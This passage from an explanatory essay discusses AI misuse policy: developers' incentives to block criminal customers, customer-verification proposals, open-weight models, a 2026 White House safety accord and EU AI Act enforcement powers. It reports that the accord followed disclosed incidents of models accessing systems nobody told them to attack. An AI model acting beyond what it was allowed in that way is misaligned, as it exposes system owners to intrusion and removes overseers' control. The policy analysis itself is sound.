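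AI developers have some reasons to block misuse. A developer known for helping to shut down a hospital could lose business customers and invite regulation. Free-trial abuse costs developers money and account theft harms their paying customers, so they would probably fight both even if they cared nothing about malware. They have the least commercial reason to stop a criminal who pays, breaks no billing rules and attacks strangers.

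This may explain why some of the largest companies are asking for rules. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026) calls for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models and for wider "Know Your Customer" checks, in which a company verifies who its riskier customers are. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls on governments to require developers, model hosts and users to secure the systems they control. A law that bound everyone would let a company be strict without losing customers to a laxer rival. Microsoft and OpenAI could also afford to comply more easily than a small competitor could, so their support is partly self-interested.

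### Models that anyone can download

The developer of an open-weight model publishes the model itself, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it. Before release, the developer can train it to refuse harmful requests, but afterwards can't monitor how people use it or close anyone's account. As of December 2026, the best open-weight models are Chinese and lag a few months behind the best closed ones. Attackers who can't get help from a closed model today will probably be able to run an equally capable model privately within a year, unless the gap widens.

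OpenAI argues that defenders can use what it calls a "defender's window", the present period in which AI gives them an advantage that may not last. If a bank's software supplier uses the best model to find a flaw in March, and an open-weight model can first find it in October, the supplier has seven months to write a fix and get customers to install it. Developers can help defenders use this time by giving vetted ones access to new models before anyone else.

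I find this convincing for software that updates itself. It is much weaker for old routers and abandoned programs, where finding a flaw first achieves little because nobody will fix it. The argument also depends on attackers having to wait for the open-weight version, but a criminal with a stolen account can use a closed model on the same day as its paying customers. Finding flaws early also does nothing to prevent phishing, and an open-weight model doesn't have to be the best to write a convincing phishing email.

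Companies that host open-weight models can impose rules even when no developer controls the models. Powerful models need expensive hardware, so many people who use open-weight models rent it. OpenAI's proposals include these hosting companies, and Microsoft's customer checks could also apply to them. Such checks would make misuse harder for casual criminals. In one case that The National CIO Review describes, an attacker used a leaked credential to set up AI services inside a victim's cloud account and then tried to get more computing power. Customer checks wouldn't have helped there, because the requests would have seemed to come from an established customer.

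The continued demand for stolen accounts suggests that many criminals still find closed models better or more convenient. While that lasts, developers' safeguards can slow them down. If open-weight models catch up, protection will have to come mostly from operating systems and security software.

### The White House accord and the EU's new powers

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary safety agreement. The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which the White House later listed as SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers that companies should have: internal controls, a team that checks that the controls work, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee that sees that problems get fixed.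 The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, notes that the accord leaves open the possibility of later laws.

The companies agreed to form the internal team and hire an outside auditor by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by January 31, 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Hiring an auditor is a little like publishing a DMARC record with a policy of "none". It is a sensible start, but counting the companies that have done it doesn't show whether they act on the findings. The federal order that got agencies to enforce DMARC had a second deadline for enforcement.

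The accord covers misuse only in part. Its controls are supposed to address risks involving cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and a company that takes this seriously would have to consider what customers do with its models. But the accord was mainly a response to models breaking into systems nobody told them to attack, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta disclosed such incidents. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the December statement, which says the controls are meant to stop models from accessing systems "in unexpected ways". That wording may not cover a model that writes ransomware for a paying criminal, since the model is doing what its user expects. A company could meet every deadline without changing how it screens customers. No developer of the leading open-weight models from China has signed the accord.

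The European Union's AI Act goes further. It requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and an accompanying code of practice (separate from the one on AI labels) lists large-scale cyberattacks among them. A developer whose model gave criminals substantial help with such attacks could therefore be in breach, even if the model did only what its users asked. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their sale and fine developers as much as for breaking the labeling rules. These powers give developers a financial reason to prevent harm to strangers, which the market mostly doesn't provide.

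The law is aimed at serious, large-scale risks, so it probably won't affect how developers handle a teenager who wants help with a small piece of malware. It also covers powerful open-weight models offered in Europe, and the threat of a fine might persuade a developer to add safeguards before publishing one. But once people have downloaded the model, the Commission has no practical way to get the copies back.
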